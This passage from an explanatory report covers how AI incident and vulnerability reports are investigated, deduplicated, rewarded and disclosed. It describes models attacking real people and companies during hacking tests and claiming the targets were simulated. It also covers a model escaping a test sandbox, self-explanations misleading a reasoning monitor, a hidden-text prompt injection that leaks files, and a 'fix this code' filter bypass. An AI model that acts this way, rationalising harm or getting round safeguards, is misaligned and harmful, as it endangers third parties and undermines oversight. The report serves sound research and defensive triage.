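The 60% figure rules out a peculiarity of the original exercise as the cause of Mythos 5's conduct, but not an effect of the failed attempts, since every scenario began with them. The reasons in the last column also matter when comparing the models. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver anything, mostly because it predicted that it would fail, so an easier target or a more capable successor might produce a different figure. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs filled the available context before reaching the turn limit.

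Test awareness is a serious alternative to better values as an explanation for the newer Anthropic models' low rates. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it keeps to its limits) in only 2% of runs, and when asked afterwards, it identified the exercise as one 45% of the time. The newer models did both far more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic credits improved training with part of the decline, while AISI says it cannot separate the effect of training from that of test awareness. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, but such training can also teach a model what an alignment test looks like.

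Awareness of an alignment test explains little of Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model rarely mentioned such a test and would presumably have behaved better if it had noticed one. Suspicion that its surroundings were fake can't account for all the attacks. In AISI's replays of the incident, Mythos 5 attacked in every run but considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of them. GPT-6 Astra suspected simulation so often that AISI left the model out of its main analysis of the incident.

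Once Mythos 5 had begun to act against the maintainer, facts showing that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the task did not stop it, but a direct prohibition usually did. The tests do not establish the broader claims that the model knowingly attacked a real person or that it thought it was a game. AISI suggests that the model engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. It suspects that training rewarded this, but acknowledges that its evidence on training is indirect.

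### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

When an investigator asks a model why it took a strange action, the answer is another output of the same system, produced afterwards and in response to a particular question. Whatever distorted the action may also distort the answer.

In July 2026, Anthropic described the break-ins during its own tests as closer to operational failures, because the Claude models involved kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

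Researchers took each tool result that Mythos 5 had received in the most serious incident and showed it, without the surrounding transcript, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the signs, so a simple lack of knowledge cannot explain why it kept calling the internet simulated.

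Mythos 5's answers also depended on how researchers asked. A general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed question about the real internet. When researchers described a question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%.

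AISI had the same difficulty with its own incident. Six of the seven models it compared often said yes when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, in situations where they went on to attack. Only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and conduct when the question was whether the maintainer was real. Because the result depended on the question, a report that a model "knew" what it was doing should quote the question the model was asked.

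Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers keep in their projects. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. It sometimes cited the date being 2026, although that was the real year. AISI listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured a simulation, whereas random confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction.

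As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. To test whether new evidence justified this, AISI gave another model the tool calls and their results, without Mythos 5's reasoning, and asked whether they supported a link between the maintainer and the exercise. The second model judged that they counted against a link in 18 of 25 runs, were neutral in six, and supported a link in one.

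Hiding the model's reasoning is a useful precaution for any reviewer. Anthropic found that a monitor designed to read its models' reasoning would have missed the most serious of its incidents, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the harm was not real. A human reviewer who starts with the model's account may be misled in the same way, and should read the actions and their results first.

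The model's written reasoning and follow-up answers are still a good source of explanations to test. AISI calls the reasoning crucial to understanding the incident, and Anthropic trusts both more in practice than its newer methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. If Harbour's stated reason for sending the file is that the user had asked it to deal with the client's request, the triager can change the user's sentence to forbid sending anything and run the mailbox again. If the file still goes out at the same rate, the user's wording was not the reason.

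## Recognising duplicates and known issues

While Harbour's triager is still working out why the assistant sent the file, five more customers report that it sent something to a stranger. The developer now has to decide how many weaknesses these reports describe, which depends on what it counts as the same weakness.

### Four tests of sameness

All six reports concern the Windows app.

| Report | What the customer found |
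|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden text in an email makes Harbour send a client's file to a stranger |
| 2 | The identical email, sent to a second customer, does the same |
| 3 | Hidden text with different wording, also in an email, does the same |
| 4 | Hidden text in a calendar invitation does the same |
| 5 | Hidden text in an attached document does the same |
| 6 | With no hidden text, a customer asks Harbour to send a file to "Anna", and it picks a stranger of that name from an old email |

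| Test | Question | Groups | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input | Are the text and files identical? | 1 and 2; 3; 4; 5; 6 | 5 |
| Same technique | Does the attack reach the model in the same way? | 1, 2 and 3; 4; 5; 6 | 4 |
| Same root cause | Did the same thing go wrong first? | 1 to 5; 6 | 2 |
| Same repair | Would one change stop the failure in each? | 1 to 6 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the developer adds the missing confirmation step, so that no file is sent until the user approves it. The developer could instead add three separate filters to strip hidden text from emails, invitations and documents, and correct the search for Anna's address. That would take four repairs, so the same six reports would count as four weaknesses under the repair test.

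Even with the confirmation step in place, Harbour would still choose the wrong Anna and leave the customer to notice.

### Why the rules of software security strain

In ordinary software, the last two tests usually give the same result, because an engineer can trace a crash to one faulty operation and correct it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, count two reports as duplicates only if they share the earliest faulty operation, so that one minimal fix blocks both. The fix must be minimal because switching off a whole feature would make every report about that feature a duplicate.

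The common shortcut of comparing callstacks, the lists of functions that were running when a program crashed, can misidentify duplicates. One bug can crash a program in several places, and different bugs can crash it in the same shared routine. When Kim and colleagues grouped 48 reproductions of ten known bugs by callstack, they got 20 groups.

Reports about a model are hard to group by root cause because its behaviour seldom comes from one faulty line of code. A cause as broad as "the model follows instructions in text written by strangers" fits nearly every reported prompt injection, so a developer who accepted it could close almost all later reports as duplicates of the first. If only reports with identical inputs counted as duplicates, a reporter could claim a second bounty by making a trivial change to the input. Checking whether one repair fixes both reports is also difficult, because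 repairs are rarely complete. If retraining cuts the failure rate from 40% to 2% for report 3 and from 40% to 15% for report 4, reviewers have to decide whether it fixed both.

Google avoided the problem of duplicate jailbreaks by leaving jailbreaks out of its AI bounty. Brown and Jaycox explained in 2024 that it was hard to write rules on duplicates that fit Google's "first reporter wins" approach, and that any model might have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all could be infeasible. They also said that a jailbreak's impact is hard to assess because it typically affects only the user's own session.

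The first reason is an objection to the payment rule. A programme that pays only for general techniques, as the universal-jailbreak bounties do, has far fewer entries to compare. The second reason applies more strongly to inputs than to techniques, because many differently worded inputs may rely on a few tricks. Excluding jailbreaks gives reporters a predictable rule, but the developer hears about fewer real failures. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to recognise duplicates.

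### How fair Anthropic's rules are

Anthropic's security bounty for its code and infrastructure also excludes jailbreaks. The bounty's May 2026 rules deal with duplicates in three ways.

Anthropic pays for the first report of a flaw, provided it can fully reproduce that report. This rewards the person who did the useful work and discourages people from sending a vague claim just to be first. It is less fair when a failure is intermittent. If a flaw shows up in 10% of runs and the triager tries ten times, they have a 35% chance of seeing nothing, and someone who reports the same flaw later and has better luck would get the money. The triager can correct this by retesting earlier unreproduced reports whenever they confirm a similar one, using the same number of runs.

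Several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty. Without this rule, someone could split one flaw into ten reports. But if a developer applies it to reports from different people, the customer who sent Harbour's report 4 earns nothing for showing that an email filter would not be enough. Outsiders usually can't tell beforehand whether two flaws share a cause. The developer can, but it saves money by deciding that they do, so it should tell the second reporter what the shared cause is.

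The third rule concerns planned repairs. Anthropic was reworking the way Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command. It still welcomed reports of ways to bypass the permission request, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the rework would fix them. It could therefore close a report as a duplicate even if nobody had found that bypass before. Anthropic published the warning in advance, and paying for every bypass of a mechanism it is about to replace would be wasteful. But the rework might not fix a bypass as expected, and the rules give no date for it. A developer can make such a rule fair by keeping each reporter's input, running it after the repair, and reopening the report under its original date if the bypass still works.

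### Comparing two reports

A triager who wants to know whether Harbour's reports 1 and 4 are duplicates can work through four steps.

1. Search the known issues, including closed ones and planned repairs. Searching by product, version, effect and tool call works better than searching by title, because people describe the same failure in many ways. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), 36,884 recorded failures of AI agents carried 999 different titles and 3,183 different descriptions, many with overlapping meanings.
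2. Compare the mechanisms. The triager writes down how the text got in, what the model did with it, which tool it called and which protection was missing. Reports 1 and 4 differ only in how the text got in.
3. Run each report's input on the other's setup. The triager puts the malicious email in the mailbox from report 4 and the invitation in the mailbox from report 1. If the invitation works only in its own mailbox, a difference in version or settings may be part of the cause.
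4. Apply the smallest likely repair to a test copy and rerun both inputs.

The last step might give these results:

| Condition | Report 1, email | Report 4, invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 6 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 |
| Filter for hidden text in emails | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Confirmation step only | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

After 6 failures in 20 runs, 20 clean runs are very unlikely to be luck, so the email filter clearly works for report 1, but it does almost nothing for report 4. If the developer had closed report 4 as a duplicate and then released only the email filter, the invitation would still work and no open report would cover it. The developer can avoid this by linking the two reports and keeping both open until each input stops working.

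The triager should test one repair at a time, because an update may contain several changes and a different one may have stopped each failure. Each test should also include ordinary requests, since a repair that stops Harbour from sending any email would make every leak look like a duplicate.

### Sorting reports by machine

Comparing every new report with every old one takes too long for a busy programme, so developers have begun using models to propose groups of duplicates. Kim and colleagues use a language model that reads each reporter's explanation alongside the crash records from four fresh reruns. It grouped all 48 reproductions correctly. By the rule of three, no errors in 48 attempts is compatible with an error rate as high as about 6%, and the true upper limit is higher because the 48 reproductions came from only ten bugs. The bugs were also crashes in Windows components, for which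 a rerun provides hard evidence.

Sorting the failures of AI agents is harder. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a model and two panels of people labelled the same 182 failed runs by type of failure. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between the two panels and 0.51 between the model and the human labels. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76, with 26 of 32 failures labelled correctly, but with so small a sample the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 91%. Most of the errors were in runs where several things had gone wrong.

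Giving each failure a single label causes trouble when a run fits more than one. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) applied fixed rules in order and labelled each failure by the first rule that matched. For one model, reversing the order would have changed the labels of 101 of its 140 failures. A triage tool should therefore record every cause it finds. Even when the labels are correct, failures that share one need further checking, because two agents can both "give up early" for unrelated reasons.

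Duplicates are hard to recognise even by comparing root causes directly, because models can disagree about which lines of code explain a vulnerability. In *ChainVul* (2026), three models each selected these lines for 93 vulnerabilities. Any two models' selections matched at only 68% to 74% on F1, a measure of overlap that reaches 100% when two selections are identical. Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since the model used for the main experiments found 88% of the lines that people considered essential.

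*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a further weakness of grouping by similar pairs. Harbour's report about a malicious invitation resembles the one about a malicious email, but it also resembles a complaint that Harbour books meetings at the wrong hour, since both involve the calendar. A chain of such pairs can put the email attack and the booking error in one group. ProbeAgent's software therefore also checks how similar the whole group is, then writes a description that must fit every member and exclude the nearest failures outside the group. If no description passes, the group stays unresolved. A triage team could send unresolved groups to a person. With error rates like these, a person should also make the final decision to close a report.

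### The Irregular case

In 2026, four AI developers announced that their models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. All the tests came from one firm, Irregular, which assesses models before release. Irregular maintained that the breaches were one issue.

| Developer | Went public | Incidents described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July; one more in September | 4 |
| OpenAI | 4 August | 1 |
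| Meta | 5 August | 1 |
| Google | 18 September | 3 |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, before Google's announcement, said the disclosures up to then concerned the same underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to a single test scenario, in which a fictional target company's name matched a real web domain.

The developers' statements support the claim of a shared fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its incidents to the accidental internet connection already described. OpenAI (2026) describes the same mistake and says Irregular told it of related incidents at other labs from the same testing environment. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular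 called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed the same security issues were behind Google's incidents.

The claim of a single scenario conflicts with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says its three July incidents each involved a different scenario, and only one involved the matching name. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. A different company name would have prevented only the incident involving the matching name. Irregular may have meant only that incident, since its post concentrates on the matching name, but it did not say so clearly.

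The phrase "not materially separate incidents" is a bigger problem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several events a single incident. He is right, because the open connection was one flaw that contributed, by the developers' own counts, to nine incidents. The number of victims is unknown, because Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain and nobody has named it. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have described break-ins at the same company.

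The repair test also gives different results for the open connection and the models' conduct. Anthropic believes that a single repair, isolating the tests from the internet, would have prevented its incidents. But it also criticised the models' reckless conduct, which isolation would not change. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reads the case as one problem at one supplier rather than four labs losing control of their models. This is a fair account of the open connection, but treating the reports as duplicates would have hidden a useful difference, since Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that the company was real, while Google's model reportedly stopped.

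OpenAI distinguished this case from two others. In one, its models escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for its tests. A triager who sorted the three cases by outcome would group them as "model attacks real systems during a test", although the models reached the internet in a different way in each.

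Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, and Google went public seven weeks later. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google did contact the affected companies. A developer that closes a report as a duplicate still has to contact those affected by its own system, because they may not be the same as the first developer's victims.

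### How incident databases merge accounts

The AI Incident Database groups press and company accounts of the same event under one numbered entry. It split Anthropic's single July post into separate entries by event. Its *Anthropic* page lists the Opus 4.7 break-in as incident 1627 and the PyPI attack as incident 1628, with four reports each. Its *Claude* page lists 16 reports for incident 1627. The extra reports added evidence about that event without raising the number of incidents.

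The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with machine-written summaries. Its entries on Meta's breach both merge separate events and list the same event twice. *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the breach with a New Mexico court order for Meta to pay $567 million over harm to children, though the two events have little in common except the company. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) lists the breach again. Anyone who counted entries would count the breach twice and could miss the court order. Two entries are too few to estimate how often these mistakes happen, but researchers who use such a database for statistics should check a sample by hand.

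### What a duplicate is worth

A second report of the same failure is evidence that the first is valid. Suppose one report in six is valid, and that within a month someone else reports the same failure for 10% of valid reports but only 1% of false ones. A second report within that month then raises the chance that the first is valid from 17% to 67%.

A second report supports the first only if the reporters reached their conclusions separately. If both used the same language model to look for flaws, it may have produced the same plausible but false claim twice. A false claim could then be as likely to recur as a true one, in which case the second report would add no evidence. Stenberg attributes curl's duplicates to several people running the same tools. Forms like FLARE-AI can also send one report to several organisations, which may each forward it to the developer as though it came from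 a different reporter. The triager can ask each reporter when and how they found the flaw, which tools they used, and whether they had already read about it.

When several people find the same flaw independently, that also suggests an attacker could find it. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, searched one company's code with 24 combinations of model and search software. They confirmed 265 root causes, of which only 14% were found by just one model. Anyone with a suitable model and the same search software could therefore have found most of the flaws. Cheaper models also found some flaws that more expensive ones missed.

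The absence of a duplicate is weaker evidence that a flaw is hard to find. Two runs of the same model in that study had between 35% and 83% of their combined findings in common, so a second search with the same tool can miss a flaw that the first one found. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in Windows. For 77 of 110 previously unknown flaws that a model found, another model had already inspected the same function without reporting a distinct bug there. Many people may have looked at a flaw that only one of them reported, and the next person to look may notice it.

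### Estimating how many flaws nobody has reported

The overlap between two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in Harbour, a second team finds 15, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 15 flaws, or 40%. If the second team's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws in Harbour, the first team found about 40% of the total. Since it found 20, the total is about 50:

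total ≈ (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

The two teams found 29 different flaws between them, so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain. That total is very uncertain because the teams had only six flaws in common, and its 95% interval runs from 33 to 113. It also depends on how reviewers decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. If a stricter reviewer decides that two of the six matches are different flaws, the estimated total rises to 75.

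The calculation assumes that one team's finding a flaw doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. That assumption fails when both teams copy flaws from the same public post. If they copied four of the shared flaws this way, those four are not evidence of how thoroughly either team searched. Without them, the teams found 16 and 11 flaws with two in common. That gives an estimate of 88, or 92 with the four added back, so the original figure of 50 was far too low.

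Shared tools have the same effect and are harder to correct for. Two teams using the same scanner will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, so their large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, every model started from the same automatically selected files, so the overlap between their findings could provide little evidence about flaws in the files left out.

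The estimate can also be too high if one team tests emails and the other tests calendar invitations, because they will find few of the same flaws. A published list of known issues has a similar effect when it leads later reporters to look elsewhere.

Capture-recapture also needs a fixed number of things to count. It can help estimate how many root causes exist in one version of Harbour, if the searches were separate. It makes little sense for individual jailbreak prompts, because a reporter can always write another one.

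## Deciding, rewarding and disclosing: how programmes apply these tests

Suppose Harbour's developer has confirmed the leak, found its cause and linked the related reports. The reporter still doesn't know whether the developer will pay for the report or let anyone publish it. Both decisions depend on the programme's rules as well as on the evidence.

### What the programmes accept

The table compares four programmes. The first column is based on OpenAI's announcement of March 2026, the second on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the third on Anthropic's security rules of May 2026, and the fourth on the current terms of Anthropic's model safety programme. "Not stated" means that the column's source doesn't mention the point, though a rule may exist.

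| | OpenAI, safety | Google, AI products | Anthropic, security | Anthropic, model safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | Agent hijacking, other harmful agent actions, leaks of OpenAI's own information, evasion of account controls | Changes to a victim's account or data, data leaks, theft of model parameters, lasting denial of service | Vulnerabilities in code and infrastructure | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats |
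| Out of scope | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment problems | Jailbreaks, harmful content, invented answers | Narrow jailbreaks, technical vulnerabilities |
| Proof | Recurrence in half of attempts for hijacking; plausible, material harm for other agent actions | Not stated | Steps to reproduce and a working demonstration | Detailed answers to a confidential set of questions |
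| Who decides | OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams | A single Google reward panel | Anthropic | Anthropic, with an internal rubric |
| Largest reward | Not stated | $20,000 | Not stated | $35,000 |
| Publication | Not stated | Not stated | After Anthropic's written confirmation | With Anthropic's express permission |

The Harbour report would fare differently under each set of rules. OpenAI could reject it because the file went out in only about a third of runs, short of the required half. Google pays up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data from its main products, but SecurityWeek lists prompt injection, the method used here, among the exclusions. Anthropic's security team might accept the leak if it were reported as a missing confirmation step in the app, but redirect it if it were reported as a model following strangers' instructions.

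### Why jailbreaks go to a separate channel

Google says a bounty is the wrong format for content problems, because it wants its bounty to bring in security and abuse reports. It asks people to report bad content inside the product instead, with details of the model and the context. Anthropic's security programme directs reports of jailbreaks to an email address.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition probably explains much of the separation. An engineer can fix a missing permission check with one change and close the report, but one change can rarely stop a model from answering a whole class of forbidden questions.

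The separation makes sense for the people making repairs, but it makes the public record uneven. A software vulnerability often gets a catalogue entry and a technical account by its finder, as Permiso's did. A complaint sent through a chatbot's button normally gets neither, so outsiders can't count such complaints or learn how many were true. Jailbreaks that do become public tend to appear in screenshots from people who bypassed the private channels.

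Bounty totals share this bias. Google had paid more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in its AI products when it launched the new programme. That figure is some evidence about the security of those products but almost none about how often they give harmful advice. A developer could provide much of the missing information by publishing how many content reports it received each year, how many it reproduced and how many led to a change.

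### Validity, severity and reward

A programme has to decide whether a report is true, how much the weakness matters and whether to pay. It may accept a report as true but judge the weakness minor or decline to pay.

| Case | Valid? | How severe? | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Logue's extraction of data through Copilot | Yes | Serious enough for Microsoft to fix | No, the product was outside the bounty |
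| The Harbour leak, under a 50% rule | Yes | High, if the files are confidential | No |
| A security risk that Anthropic handles by updating its documentation | Yes | Too low for a repair, in Anthropic's view | $100, at Anthropic's discretion |
| A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today | Yes | "Informational" on Anthropic's draft scale | Depends on the programme |

Many exclusions are choices about which risks a company will pay to hear about. Anthropic's security bounty doesn't normally pay for denial-of-service attacks, however well a reporter demonstrates one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a mode that accepts every edit automatically, and other software may then run an edited file. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on, so a reporter could describe the behaviour accurately and reproduce it every time without being paid.

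Non-payment therefore does not show that a report was false. Readers need to know why the programme closed it, and even the stated reason can be unclear if the programme uses one label for both false claims and unwanted ones. It would help if programmes recorded the three decisions in separate fields and sent all three to the reporter.

Severity can also change after a reporter has finished the work. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This is reasonable for deciding how fast to act, but it would be a bad basis for payment because a reporter who leaked the technique could earn more than one who kept it confidential. Programmes that pay by severity should score every technique as if attackers already knew it.

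### Who checks the developer

The developer can usually verify a report better than anyone else, because it has the logs and the old versions and can run the model with its filters on or off. But it also pays the bounty, and a confirmed failure may embarrass it or drive customers away. Anthropic's security rules let the company decide "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists.

Outsiders often cannot check the result. After Pliny the Liberator published the supposed Fable 5 jailbreaks, Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, according to SecurityWeek. Only Anthropic had the records to do that review. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found a similar problem with several of the models' best test scores, some of which depend on internal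 tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. It adds that such practices are common among AI companies and Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for opening up this process. Researchers would use standard reports and agreed rules of conduct, to make their findings easier for developers to reproduce and sort. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it might affect, since many jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

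Safe harbours already exist, but the protection they give depends on their wording. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if a researcher follows its guidelines. This is useful protection, but Anthropic also makes the final decision on whether the researcher followed them, so the company being criticised decides whether its critic is protected. The guidelines also forbid researchers to keep any data they collect. This protects customers, but a researcher who obeyed the rule literally could have little evidence left if Anthropic later disputed the report. An exception for data from the researcher's own test accounts would solve most of this problem.

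An appeal takes less effort than any other form of outside review. A reviewer who had no part in the first decision reruns the input, and someone outside the company does too if the possible harm is serious. A coordination centre such as CERT/CC can help when several developers' systems have the same weakness. CERT/CC also advises judging whether a flaw exists separately from its claimed impact. This suits AI disputes because the two sides often agree about the output but disagree about the danger.

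Outside review costs money and can expose sensitive information. Someone must pay for the staff and the runs, and a rare failure can require hundreds of runs. Logs may contain customers' data, and details of a filter can help people evade it. Each additional person who sees a working jailbreak for biological weapons could leak it.

These objections justify limiting outside review to appeals and serious cases, but not ruling it out. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have already tested several versions of Anthropic's jailbreak filters before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, so confidential access is practical. However, those tests took place under agreements with the developer. A reviewer who settles disputes also needs the right to publish a verdict the developer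 dislikes, though the verdict can leave out the prompt.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous requests, so a way around the filters might give anyone abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

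#### The report and the order

Anthropic privately showed the Amazon researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who has given the most detailed public description of it. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

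Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. A source also told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials.

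Amazon did not confirm any of these details in its statement. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share what they discuss.

On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company. That evening, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing them. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

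#### The competing accounts

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and a demonstration that identified a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

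In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials described a much worse problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix a problem.

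In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when Kessler was asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

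Moussouris thought the researchers had not bypassed anything, because defenders need a model that can fix code and test the result. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her reading is valuable, but Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she does not describe rerunning the work herself. Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken with technical staff involved, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

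#### What was established

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities through the reported technique | Amazon's researchers reported it, and Anthropic accepts it |
| In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability | Anthropic accepts it |
| Weaker models can produce the same results | Anthropic says its tests confirmed it |
| The technique opened the model's full cyber abilities | Officials asserted it, and Anthropic denies it |
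| The safeguards failed | Anthropic calls it a borderline case, and Moussouris says there was no bypass |
| A new filter blocks the technique | Anthropic puts the rate at over 99% |

The two sides agree on more of the facts than their statements suggest. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique had got one of these past the filters. On that account, the report was valid because the filters missed something they were meant to block, and the dispute was about severity.

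The exploit code is harder to classify. In July Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, but a script that tests a repair often has to try to trigger the original flaw. Moussouris could therefore call it a test while an official called it an attack.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models answers only part of the government's concern. It tested whether those models could find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's examples, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 would find in harder code with the same technique. The publicly known vulnerabilities are particularly weak evidence of what a model can find, because descriptions of them may have been in its training data. A better test would give the "fix this code" request to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and several weaker models, using unpublished code with planted flaws of increasing difficulty.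 The officials would have been right to worry if Fable 5 found flaws that only Mythos 5 could also find, while Anthropic would have been right if the filters limited Fable 5 to the level of the weaker models.

#### Later checks and the outcome

Anthropic trained a new filter to target the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the attacker may get only information too vague to be useful. As a result of the change, Fable 5 wrongly flags more ordinary coding requests. The 99% figure doesn't measure how the filter handles a reworded request.

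CAISI came closest to an independent check. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is a developer's summary of a government view, and it concerns the safeguards in general rather than Amazon's examples. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, says its testers helped improve the protections and that the latest version further reduces the risk of misuse. She doesn't describe the original report or say whether the order was justified.

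However, a researcher named Armbruster says that when he retested Fable 5 after its return, it again produced detailed plans for a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) when he presented the request as defensive research. Notebookcheck cautions that nobody has corroborated this. He also used a different request from Amazon's and reached the model through another company's coding product, so his result neither confirms nor refutes Amazon's.

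The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. His letter also cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and cooperate on releases, and the Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

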